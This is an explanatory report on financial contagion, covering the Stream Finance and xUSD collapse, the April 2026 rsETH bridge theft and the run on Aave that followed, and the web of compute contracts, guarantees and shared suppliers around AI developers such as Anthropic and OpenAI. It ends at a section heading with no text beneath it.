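Stream did not cause every failure that week. USDX, a $600 million stablecoin, fell to $0.34 after holders tried to redeem it, but Chaos Labs traces the likely shortfall in USDX's reserves to the October crash. That crash may have damaged both Stream and USDX.

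### What on-chain data would have shown

A stress test using only public blockchain data could have found the loops in October, since CBB and Schlag did. It could also have identified the fixed oracles and the vaults that had lent against xUSD. Hyperithm, an investment manager, said on 28 October that it had removed all its exposure to xUSD, although Rekt reports that Hyperithm later had $2.6 million stuck in a vault that lent against the token.

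Tovanich and colleagues tested Compound by lowering the prices of ether and bitcoin. The same scenario would have left xUSD at $1.27 in Euler's markets, so the loans against it would have looked safe. A useful test would have lowered xUSD's market price while leaving the oracle's price unchanged. At a market price of $0.26, the $107 million of collateral on Plasma would have been worth about $22 million, and no liquidations would have limited the lenders' losses.

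Such a test could not have detected the missing $93 million, because the fund manager had invested it outside the blockchain. It would also have missed private agreements, such as the one that, according to Elixir, let it redeem xUSD at a dollar when other creditors could not.

Analysts who studied the public data disagreed about how much backing there was. CBB's figures imply about 32 cents of assets per dollar borrowed, while Schlag thought the backing of the whole Stream and Elixir system was probably below 10 cents per dollar. Neither could rule out that Stream had more money elsewhere. According to Omelchenko, Stream's operator claimed on 29 October to have an insurance fund of over $10 million and said that all positions outside the main wallet were "fully liquid immediately".

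A cautious tester could value all off-chain assets at zero. Stream would have failed this test on CBB's figures, but so might a sound fund that kept most of its money on a centralized exchange. Publishing proof of its reserves would help such a fund only if it also disclosed its debts.

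## The run on Aave in April 2026

In April 2026, depositors pulled billions of dollars out of Aave after hackers stole rsETH tokens from another protocol and used them as collateral on Aave. Each rsETH token represents ether that its owner has staked and restaked through a protocol called Kelp DAO. Aave's code worked as designed, but Aave was vulnerable because it had lent a great deal of ether against this one token.

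In January, Aave had raised the limit on borrowing wrapped ether (WETH, a form of ether that programs can handle like any other token) against rsETH from 72% to 93% of the rsETH's value, according to Galaxy Research (2026). This made looping much more attractive, because an investor with $100 could now build a position of up to $1,429, rather than $357. Tokens similar to rsETH earned about 3.5% a year and WETH loans cost 2.31% just before the theft, so a position at the new limit would have returned about 19% a year on the investor's $100.

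By 20 April, borrowers in Aave's main Ethereum market owed about $1.16 billion of WETH against rsETH, and three of them owed almost half of that. A borrower can be liquidated once they owe more than 95% of their collateral's value, so the borrowers other than the hackers needed at least $1.09 billion of collateral to avoid liquidation. If all of it was rsETH, that was about 70% of the rsETH that existed before the theft.

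### The theft

Kelp's bridge to other blockchains keeps the locked rsETH in a program on Ethereum called the adapter. When someone sends claims back from another chain, the adapter should release the rsETH only after a message confirms that the chain has destroyed the claims. To check these messages, Kelp relied on a single verifier run by LayerZero Labs, which makes the bridge software.

The attackers took over two of the servers that the verifier used to read the other blockchain and flooded the rest with traffic, so that the verifier switched to the two they controlled. Those servers reported a transfer that had never happened. At 17:35 UTC on 18 April, the adapter released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. LayerZero tentatively blames the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

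Selling so many tokens would have crashed their price, so the attackers borrowed against most of them instead. They deposited 89,567 rsETH on Aave, which valued it at $221 million, and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all in WETH. Aave's service providers published these figures in *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) on the protocol's governance forum. The largest loan was $121.3 million against $131.1 million of rsETH, a health factor of 131.1 × 0.95 ÷ 121.3 = 1.03, so it was safe under Aave's rules. But the attackers had no reason to repay, so in effect they sold the tokens to Aave's depositors for 87 cents on the dollar.

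Aave has nine guardians who can halt its markets in an emergency if five of them agree. They blocked new deposits of rsETH and new loans against it 77 minutes after the theft, too late to stop the attackers.

### How the run spread from pool to pool

The attackers had borrowed mostly WETH, so any loss would fall first on WETH depositors. The depositors could not know how large the loss would be, and withdrawing cost them almost nothing. Within hours they had withdrawn all the WETH that was not on loan, which brought utilisation to 100%.

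*KelpDAO Postmortem* (2026) traces the spread hour by hour through the interest rates on loans:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 17:35 | The adapter releases the rsETH |
| 18 April, 18:52 | Aave's guardians freeze rsETH |
| 18 April, 19:00 | The rate on WETH loans jumps from 2.31% to 8.35% |
| 19 April, 04:00 | The rate on USDT loans reaches its ceiling of 14% |
| 19 April, 05:00 | The rate on USDC loans reaches 14% |
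| 19 April, 12:00 | The rate on USDe loans peaks at 16% |
| 20 April, about 02:00 | The guardians stop new borrowing against WETH |

USDT and USDC had no connection to rsETH, but a depositor whose WETH was stuck could still use it as collateral to borrow them. Suppose someone had $1 million of WETH in the pool and Aave would lend up to 80% of its value. They could borrow $800,000 of USDC. If the WETH turned out to be safe, they could repay the loan later and get the WETH back. If the pool turned out to have lost most of its WETH, they could keep the USDC and never repay, and the loss would pass to the USDC depositors.

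The guardians stopped borrowing against WETH partly to keep stress from reaching the stablecoins, but USDT loans had hit their ceiling 22 hours earlier. It is unclear how much of the shortage borrowing against WETH caused, and ordinary withdrawals alone could have caused it. On 18 April borrowers had 79.5% of the USDC deposits and 78.6% of the USDT deposits, so withdrawals of little more than a fifth of deposits would empty either pool. Both pools were empty by 20 April.

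USDe, a stablecoin issued by Ethena, followed for a different reason. Many investors had been looping it, borrowing USDC and USDT on Aave against USDe or an interest-bearing version of it. They earned 4–5% on the collateral, but the interest rate on their loans suddenly rose to about 14%. They rushed to swap their collateral for stablecoins and repay the loans, removing about $1.66 billion of USDe and its interest-bearing version from Aave.

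Interest rates, the usual defence against a run, were too low to keep depositors from leaving. Aave later estimated that WETH depositors on Ethereum might lose 1.54% of their money, and at 8.35% a year, they would need more than two months to earn that back.

On 19 April, Aave's risk managers lowered the top rate on WETH loans to 3% in four markets outside Ethereum, and the next day they made a similar cut on Ethereum. They worried that interest would push loopers into liquidation. At 8.35%, a loan with a health factor of 1.01 would become eligible for liquidation in about six weeks if its collateral gained no value. But the lower rates also gave loopers who could afford to stay less reason to repay, and the trapped depositors were waiting for those repayments.

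WETH utilisation stayed at 100% for the rest of April, because somebody withdrew each repayment as soon as it arrived. A depositor who replied to the *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* pointed out that people with automated programs could catch these repayments but ordinary depositors could not. Every withdrawal also left less money in the pool to absorb the loss, and $92 million is 1.5% of a $6 billion pool but 3.1% of a $3 billion one.

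### How much money left

Estimates of the outflow range from $6 billion to more than $15 billion, mainly because they cover different periods and count different things. Sandmark's *Aave Restores WETH Collateral Limits as rsETH Recovery Effort Gains Ground* (2026) gives the lowest, a $6 billion fall in total value locked. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026) reports $9 billion in net outflows over the first two days. ForkLog's *Kelp Hack Triggers $15 Billion Withdrawal from Aave* (2026) cites the highest estimate, from an analyst known as EmberCN.

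| Source | Amount | Period | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandmark | $6 billion | Not given | Total value locked |
| Galaxy Research | $8.45 billion | First two days | Total value locked, from $26.4 billion to $17.9 billion |
| Bloomberg Law | About $9 billion | To 20 April | Net outflows |
| *KelpDAO Postmortem* | $14 billion | To 27 April | All deposits in the main Ethereum market |
| ForkLog | $15.1 billion | To 22 April | All deposits |

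A lending protocol's total value locked usually excludes coins on loan, while the last two rows include them. The difference is large when loopers unwind. Suppose a looper repays $93 of WETH and takes back $100 of rsETH, and a trapped depositor then withdraws the $93. Total deposits have fallen by $193, but the coins left in the protocol have fallen by only $100. The $15.1 billion therefore overstates how much money people took out, although total deposits did fall by about a third within four days.

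Some of the money went to SparkLend, a competitor that had decided in late January to stop accepting rsETH and had almost none left by 9 April. SparkLend took in $1.6 billion over the ten days after the theft, though its rate on WETH loans briefly hit 90.6% on the first evening. But Morpho lost $1.5 billion of deposits even though it had only about $1 million of exposure to rsETH, in two separate markets.

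### Two ways to divide the loss

After the theft, the adapter held 40,373 rsETH to back 152,577 rsETH on other chains, a shortfall of 112,204 rsETH. It was up to Kelp to decide who would bear the shortfall, and Aave worked out two possibilities.

In the first, everyone who owned rsETH on any chain would share the loss. Each token would lose 112,204 ÷ (629,689 + 112,204), or 15.1% of its value. In the second, rsETH on Ethereum would keep its full value, because Kelp still held the staked ether behind it. Tokens on other chains would be worth only 40,373 ÷ 152,577, or 26.5% of their former value. Aave's bad debt would be:

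| WETH pool | All rsETH shares the loss | Only rsETH on other chains bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $91.8 million (1.5% of deposits) | None |
| Mantle | $10.4 million (9.5%) | $77.7 million (71.5%) |
| Arbitrum | $10.3 million (3.1%) | $88.4 million (26.7%) |
| Base | $6.1 million (3.0%) | $47.5 million (23.3%) |
| Ink | $1.7 million (2.2%) | $13.9 million (18.0%) |
| Total, including smaller losses | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |

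The same number of tokens is missing in both cases, but Aave's depositors lose almost twice as much in the second because each borrower's surplus collateral absorbs only the first part of the loss on that borrower's own loan. Suppose ten borrowers each owe 93 against rsETH worth 100, and the collateral loses 150 in total. If all ten share the loss equally, each has 85 left and the depositors lose 8 on each loan, or 80 in total. If it falls on two of them, each of the two has 25 left and the depositors lose 68 on each loan, or 136 in total, because the other eight borrowers' surplus absorbs none of the loss.

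In the Eisenberg–Noe model, everyone knows in advance how a shortfall will be divided, but here people argued about it on the forum for days. Some depositors on Ethereum said that anyone using another chain had accepted the risk of bridges. Others replied that Kelp's documents gave every rsETH holder the same right to the underlying ether. A WETH depositor on Arbitrum objected that he had never touched rsETH and had moved his ether there through Arbitrum's own bridge. He seems to have had the best case for being spared, but he would have lost about a quarter of his deposit in the second scenario. Galaxy Research noted that this scenario would also happen if Kelp did nothing.

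Aave's reserve for bad debt, Umbrella, was little help. Its WETH fund held about $54 million and covered only the Ethereum market. It could have paid around 60% of the loss there in the first scenario and nothing in the second. Stakers must give 20 days' notice to leave, and by 20 April the owners of 80% of the fund had given notice. Aave's service providers wanted to pause the fund to keep the money in. Several forum users objected that this would break its published terms, which promised automatic payment and a fixed notice period. A fund is a weak buffer if its backers can leave shortly before a loss becomes official, but changing the terms in a crisis may leave it without backers next time.

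The DAO also had a treasury of $181 million. About $54 million of that was in AAVE, its own token, which would probably have lost value if the DAO had needed to sell it to cover losses.

### Why nobody liquidated the loans

On the open market, rsETH fell as much as 19% below its usual price against ether. The fall triggered no liquidations, though with so many thinly secured loans it should have triggered a wave of them. *KelpDAO Postmortem* cites hourly data from Datum Labs that show no rsETH loan past the point of liquidation between 15 and 26 April.

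Aave's oracle priced rsETH using Kelp's own exchange rate, which was frozen. As in LlamaRisk's stablecoin example, the accounts showed no bad debt, so Umbrella had nothing to pay.

The frozen price probably helped in the short run. Seventeen borrowers on Ethereum, who together owed $818 million, had health factors below 1.05. A 15% cut in the oracle's price would have made all their loans eligible for liquidation at once. Liquidators would have struggled to get WETH to repay the loans, and would have found few buyers for the rsETH.

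Sevim and Torres had stress-tested Aave liquidations for ezETH, a token similar to rsETH, in a paper that appeared the same month. The test covered a market on the Linea blockchain where borrowers could owe up to 75% of their collateral's value. Testing liquidations was reasonable, but the run in April started without any liquidations of rsETH.

A fall in the price of ether could have made things much worse. A liquidator who seizes WETH collateral normally gets WETH, but if the pool is fully lent out, the liquidator can only get a claim on it. Aave estimated that a 20% fall in ether would make $53 million of loans on Ethereum eligible for liquidation and leave only $169,000 of bad debt. For a 50% fall, the figures were $940 million and $101 million. These bad-debt estimates assume that liquidators keep working, which was doubtful while the pools were fully lent out.

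### What the bank models would have missed

A default-cascade model would have captured the first link, from the hole in Kelp's bridge to the loss on Aave's loans, but nothing after it. If WETH deposits lose 1.5% of their value, the USDC loans they secure are still good, so the USDC pool loses nothing. The USDC pool was empty within two days, yet it would also have passed a test like the one done on Compound, in which only a negative net worth causes a run.

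Fire-sale models also miss the main channel, because they rely on a fall in prices that forces someone to sell. The unwinding of the USDe loops came closest to this, but the cost of borrowing caused it. Both kinds of model also make the damage depend on the size of the initial loss, but Aave's depositors withdrew many times the $193 million that the attackers had borrowed from it.

The run looks more like the one in Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model, in which a bank promises depositors their money on demand but has lent it out for longer. It is sensible for depositors to stay unless they expect others to leave, in which case it is sensible to leave first. The same bank can therefore be stable or suffer a run, depending on what depositors expect. Deposit insurance or a lender of last resort can rule out the run, because depositors then have no reason to hurry.

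Public blockchains may make such runs faster. In a bank run, some depositors leave their money in because they know less than others or hold different beliefs. *Vault as a credit instrument* argues that these differences dampen runs on ordinary lenders but not in DeFi, where everyone can see the same figures. On Aave, anyone could watch utilisation climb towards 100% and work out how long they had left to withdraw.

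The theory fits the stablecoin pools better than the WETH pools. WETH depositors were trying to escape an existing loss that somebody would have to bear. USDC depositors had no such loss to fear at first, and staying became dangerous mostly because others were withdrawing.

### DeFi United and the frozen ether

Around 23 April, Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, began organising a coalition called DeFi United to replace the missing ether. According to a proposal on Goverland, the first contributors included Kulechov, Lido, EtherFi, Ethena, Mantle and the Ink Foundation. Many had a financial interest in the rescue. Mantle's market faced the largest proportional losses, EtherFi issues another restaking token that people loop on Aave, and the supply of Ethena's USDe had shrunk by $2.08 billion. They were in much the same position as the healthy banks in Rogers and Veraart's model, which rescue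 a failing bank because its collapse would cost them more than the rescue.

The coalition needed about 105,847 ETH, or roughly $245 million. By 29 April it had pledges for 138,710 ETH but had received only 46,945 ETH, 44% of what it needed. Most of the remaining pledges depended on DAO votes, including a vote by Aave's own DAO on 25,000 ETH. Other firms lent to the empty pools, with Tron DAO and the exchange HTX supplying $20 million of USDT and Renzo, a competitor of Kelp's, supplying $10 million of stablecoins. Contributions later passed $320 million, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*.

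Bloomberg Law's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) calls the Aave rescue the largest coordinated rescue in DeFi's history and mentions worries about moral hazard. Those worries are understandable, because Aave had earned fees on very thinly secured loans and outsiders were now paying for much of the damage.

The attackers had moved some of the stolen money, 30,766 ETH worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum, a layer-2 network with a 12-member security council. On the night of 20 April, nine members voted to take it back. They briefly changed the program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, used it to send an order in the attackers' name, and moved the ether to an address that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders could unlock. The attackers immediately began moving their other 75,700 ETH to new addresses. Many people welcomed the result, but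 the same power would let nine members take anyone's ether on Arbitrum.

A group of American families then claimed the ether. They had won terrorism judgments against North Korea worth more than $877 million before interest and had never been paid, according to Unchained. They argued that if North Korea had stolen the ether, it was North Korean property and they could collect it. On 1 May they obtained a court order barring Arbitrum's DAO from moving it. Aave's company replied that a thief does not own what he steals and that nobody had proved who the thief was, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026). A week later the court let Arbitrum's DAO vote to send the ether to Aave's company. The Defiant notes that the ruling did not settle whether the families could still claim it.

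The rescuers planned to turn the donated ether into rsETH and put it into the adapter in stages, according to The Defiant. They also had to close the attackers' loans, which Aave's accounts still showed as safe. Aave's token holders voted to change the oracle's price of rsETH temporarily so that liquidators could seize the collateral. The rsETH went to an account that DeFi United controlled. Guavy's *Aave Liquidates Final rsETH Positions, Progress Made in DeFi United Recovery Effort* adds that the liquidation did not draw on Umbrella.

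On 18 May Aave restored its normal limits on borrowing against WETH in its main markets. Kelp later returned the last 20,374 rsETH to the adapter, bringing the total to more than 116,000, and Aave said all its markets were working normally, according to Digital Money Box's *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery* (2026). The donors had covered the shortfall, but most of the ether the attackers had borrowed was still missing.

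Many of the deposits had not returned by November 2026, when Aave's markets held about $16.4 billion, compared with $26.4 billion before the theft, though changes in cryptocurrency prices affect both figures. That month LlamaRisk proposed freezing three more collateral tokens on Aave, together worth $538.6 million, according to EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026). One was osETH, another token for staked ether. Its owners had deposited $279.4 million of osETH and owed $256.6 million of WETH, or 92% of the collateral's value.

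## The web of compute contracts and guarantees around AI developers

AI developers' largest obligations are promises to pay suppliers for computing over many years, rather than deposits that can be withdrawn overnight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in a 10 November 2026 version of the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about ten times the total held in DeFi two weeks earlier.

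Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies own the buildings and chips, and Anthropic's promise to pay helps them borrow to build.

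Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describe the largest contracts in the filing:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
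| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for more of Google's chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | Cost depends on delivery and other conditions |

The first three contracts are take-or-pay. The SpaceXAI contracts are much looser, and SpaceXAI can also cancel them, which would save Anthropic money but reduce its capacity. Anthropic leaves the estimate in the last row out of its table of obligations. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies another $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that include a right to terminate.

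Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its suppliers. According to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), about 80% of its $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Anthropic has the opposite problem from a bank, because it must pay its suppliers for many years while its income could disappear in months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

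OpenAI has made commitments of a similar size, but outsiders know less about the terms. In autumn 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and newspapers reported a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion over roughly five years. It makes little sense to compare these year-old headline totals with Anthropic's minimums without knowing how much OpenAI could cancel.

### Suppliers as shareholders, lenders and guarantors

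Several suppliers also finance their customers. Zinner reports that Google agreed in March 2026 to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and to provide up to $20 billion more if certain conditions are met. Amazon agreed in April to buy about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and provide up to $15 billion more, and it also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to the company. Microsoft also owns shares in Anthropic, and it held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025.

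Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (IOUs) in place of rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). At 9%, $100 of unpaid rent would grow to about $156 in five years. The notes let Anthropic keep more cash now, but they increase the amount Broadcom would lose if Anthropic failed later.

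Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has promised to repay some of its partners' debts if they cannot. These guarantees could reach $118 billion, including up to $105 billion for construction connected with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The main project is a campus in Ohio called PORTS-Pike, where OpenAI has promised to use only Nvidia equipment.

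The $118 billion is a maximum, because the guarantees take effect in stages as construction proceeds. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November that the guarantee for the Ohio campus applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). This protects Nvidia from projects that never start, but not from a finished data centre whose tenant stops paying, which would probably cost it far more.

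### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit. But its cash has fallen by $3 billion, and it holds shares that may turn out to be worth very little.

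Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 that large cloud companies and chipmakers had invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). This is a fairly small part of the suppliers' balance sheets, but the recipients depend on it, and Barr said they will eventually need to replace it with revenue from customers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

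Circular financing also makes losses correlated. If demand for AI disappoints, the chipmaker sells fewer chips, its shares in developers lose value, and lenders may ask it to honour its guarantees. If each of these had a 5% chance of happening in a given year and they were independent, all three would happen together about once in 8,000 years. If weak demand causes all three, they could happen together as often as once in 20 years. The used chips held as collateral would also lose value, because they would be hard to sell when every developer was cutting back.

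Some of the support would also shrink when a developer most needed it. Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so Anthropic could be short of both sales income and Google's cash at the same time.

A supplier using its profits to buy a developer's shares somewhat resembles Stream Finance's loop. But Stream's loop consisted of debt, so its lenders went unpaid, whereas the supplier can lose its whole investment without defaulting on anyone. Guarantees are riskier for the supplier because they can force it to pay out more money after things have gone wrong.

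### The Federal Reserve's figures

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026 has a new section on borrowing to build data centres. It covers seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) give its main figures:

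| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| The seven companies' debt on their balance sheets | About $800 billion |
| Leases they have signed that have not started | More than $1 trillion |
| Their take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | More than $2 trillion |
| All outstanding public debt for advanced computing | More than $1.1 trillion |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion |

The Fed warns that the amounts for leases, contracts and guarantees are undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt. A dollar due in ten years is counted as a full dollar, though at an interest rate of 5% it is worth only 61 cents today. If Anthropic paid the $110 billion minimum it owes Amazon in ten equal yearly instalments, the commitment would be worth about $85 billion today at the same rate. A company with a take-or-pay contract also gets computing capacity for its money if it uses what it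 has reserved, and a guarantor may never have to pay.

Adding Anthropic's $900.9 billion to the Fed's total would also be a mistake, because the same dollar can meet obligations in both figures. For example, Anthropic might pay Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft might use that money to rent the data centre.

The figures are still worrying because the seven companies may have to cover other firms' losses. A long lease from a company with good credit lets a weaker data-centre builder borrow without immediately affecting the stronger company's balance sheet. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the resulting debt. The banks are exposed to a mix of large technology companies, data-centre builders, private lenders and utilities, so much of their exposure is probably quite safe.

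Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. When the New York Fed surveyed 23 people in finance in September and October, 87% named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% of the 20 people in its spring survey.

Barr said he was not very worried about direct losses, because the boom still relies on a limited amount of debt and the largest banks have plenty of capital. He was more concerned about hedge funds, which have borrowed heavily and might have to sell quickly if prices fell. Such a fire sale could start without any AI developer missing a payment. He also warned that opaque financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

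### If a developer could not pay

If an AI developer defaulted, losses could pass to its cloud company, then to the firm that borrowed to build the data centre, and then to private lenders and banks. Each step would absorb part of the loss.

A developer's first buffer against a shortfall is its own cash and credit. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion, according to Sean. Together, that is about twice what it owes over the following year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year, while its obligations will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If revenue stopped growing, the gap would use up the buffer in 2030, or sooner once salaries and other costs are included.

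Anthropic could delay this by cancelling its SpaceXAI contracts, and its stock market listing has since raised more money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees. The final price was higher. A default therefore looks unlikely in the next year or two.

If a developer defaulted, its cloud company would still have the computers and could rent them to someone else, though probably for less. Anthropic's minimum payments average about $16.5 billion a year to Google, $11 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft over the length of the contracts. These companies could probably cover the loss of those payments from their profits and keep paying rent on their data centres, so the default would spread no further. But a smaller cloud company that had borrowed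 heavily to serve one or two developers might not be able to pay its own bills.

The borrower behind a data centre is often a company that owns a single site or a batch of chips and repays its debt from the rent. If the rent stopped, the company's owners would lose their investment first. The company could look for another tenant, and if it still couldn't repay its debt, a guarantor such as Nvidia might have to pay.

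What remained would fall on the lenders, usually in a fixed order. In mid-2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging a roughly $36 billion deal in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them directly to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which found no confirmation at the time that the deal had closed. The reported plan was to issue $31 billion of A notes and $4.5 billion of B notes, with Broadcom supporting the chips' resale value for the senior notes. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying before the company had repaid any of the debt, and that the B notes took losses first:

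| Chips sell for | Loss on B notes | Loss left for A notes or Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | $2.5 billion | None |
| $25 billion | $4.5 billion | $6 billion |
| $15 billion | $4.5 billion | $16 billion |

The B notes give little protection against a large fall in chip prices, so protection against such a fall depends largely on how much of the chips' value Broadcom has guaranteed.

Banks would lose money if they had lent to one of these companies, or to a private lender whose own investors could not absorb the loss. If the largest US banks lost 5% of their $1 trillion exposure, they would lose $50 billion, only 7% of the losses that the Fed's 2026 stress test found they could survive. But an AI crash could also cause a recession, and the $50 billion would then come on top of the losses in the test.

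### Why a cascade may be unlikely

John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August 2026 that he was not very worried about borrowing for AI because companies with high earnings were managing it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, said that data-centre construction was less than half the size of the American housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). The comparison is useful, although Apollo makes money from arranging AI debt.

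The main suppliers' profits are the best argument against a cascade. Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its third quarter, so two quarters of profit at that rate would more than cover its maximum guarantees. The Fed notes that the large cloud companies' strong cash flows reduced their need to borrow until this year. Suppliers also have good reason to give a struggling developer more time, since its failure would leave them with idle computers and worthless shares.

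This argument is stronger for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which earn a lot from other businesses, than for Nvidia. Nvidia makes most of its money from AI chips, and it would probably have to honour its guarantees just as its sales were falling. Oracle and the smaller cloud companies are also weaker than the largest three. A cascade therefore seems unlikely to bring down the biggest suppliers, but a developer's default could well ruin some smaller cloud companies and their lenders.

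Glasserman and Young's low estimate of contagion between banks is little reassurance about AI developers, because it relied on banks owing most of their debts to outsiders, while an AI developer owes most of its money to suppliers. If 95% of a developer's debts were to other firms in the network, the same formula with a 1% chance of failure would give an upper limit of 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 20%, compared with 1.75% for the European banks. Real losses could be far below that limit, but the formula would not rule out large ones.

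### What a clearing model would need

Anthropic's filing provides only part of one row of the liabilities matrix that an Eisenberg–Noe calculation requires:

| Information needed | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Debts between each pair of firms | Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Most of OpenAI's minimums and cancellation rights |
| Support from suppliers | The maximum amounts for Anthropic, and Nvidia's $118 billion ceiling | The revenue targets for Google's money and the capacity targets for Amazon's |
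| What creditors would recover | A few details of the debt deals | Prices in the chip leases, and what used chips would sell for in a crash |
| Who holds the debt | The types of lender, and totals for large banks | How much each private lender holds |

Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the targets and chip prices. American rules allow this for information that a company considers private and not material to investors. The Fed's figures combine seven companies, so they do not supply the missing details. Modellers could spread the totals evenly, as they often do for banks, but that could hide the smaller cloud companies most likely to fail.

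Even with complete data, the standard model would not fit these contracts. It treats all debts as due at once, so Anthropic would appear insolvent, owing $900.9 billion with less than $150 billion to pay it. The model leaves out Anthropic's future revenue and the computing it has yet to receive. A better model would go year by year, with assumptions about revenue and about which contracts each firm would cancel. It would also have to include guarantees, which create a new debt only when someone else fails to pay.

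The model's rule of sharing losses in proportion to claims would also need to change. When Amazon's $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic fall due, Amazon can take repayment by withholding money it owes Anthropic under other contracts. If it could still do this in a default, it might recover most of those loans while other creditors waited.

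## Shared suppliers and shared models among AI developers

A default spreads through unpaid debts, but several AI developers can also fail together if a supplier they share stops working. Companies that build products on AI models run a similar risk because many of them rely on the same few models.

### Clouds and chips

The table lists the main suppliers of five frontier developers, according to company announcements, filings and news reports from 2025 and 2026. Suppliers in bold serve at least two of the five. A developer that uses its own data centres or chips counts as its own customer.

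| Developer | Data centres | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | **Microsoft**, **Oracle**, **Amazon**, **Google**, **CoreWeave** | **Nvidia**, **AMD**, **Amazon**, Cerebras |
| Anthropic | **Amazon**, **Google**, **Microsoft**, **SpaceXAI** | **Nvidia**, **Google**, **Amazon** |
| Google | **Google** | **Google** |
| Meta | Meta, **Google**, **CoreWeave** | **Nvidia**, **AMD**, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | **SpaceXAI**, **Oracle** | **Nvidia** |

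Nvidia supplies every developer here except Google, which trains and runs its Gemini models on its own chips. Fewer companies make the chips than design them. TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-speed memory used with them. An earthquake in Taiwan could delay every developer's expansion, whatever mix of chips it had ordered.

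A chip shortage would be a slow crisis, because existing data centres would keep running while new chips ran short over months. If a cloud company's network failed, the models running there would stop within minutes. A developer that uses several clouds could move its work to another one, but only if it had spare capacity there and software that runs on that cloud's chips. Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips each need different software.

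### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

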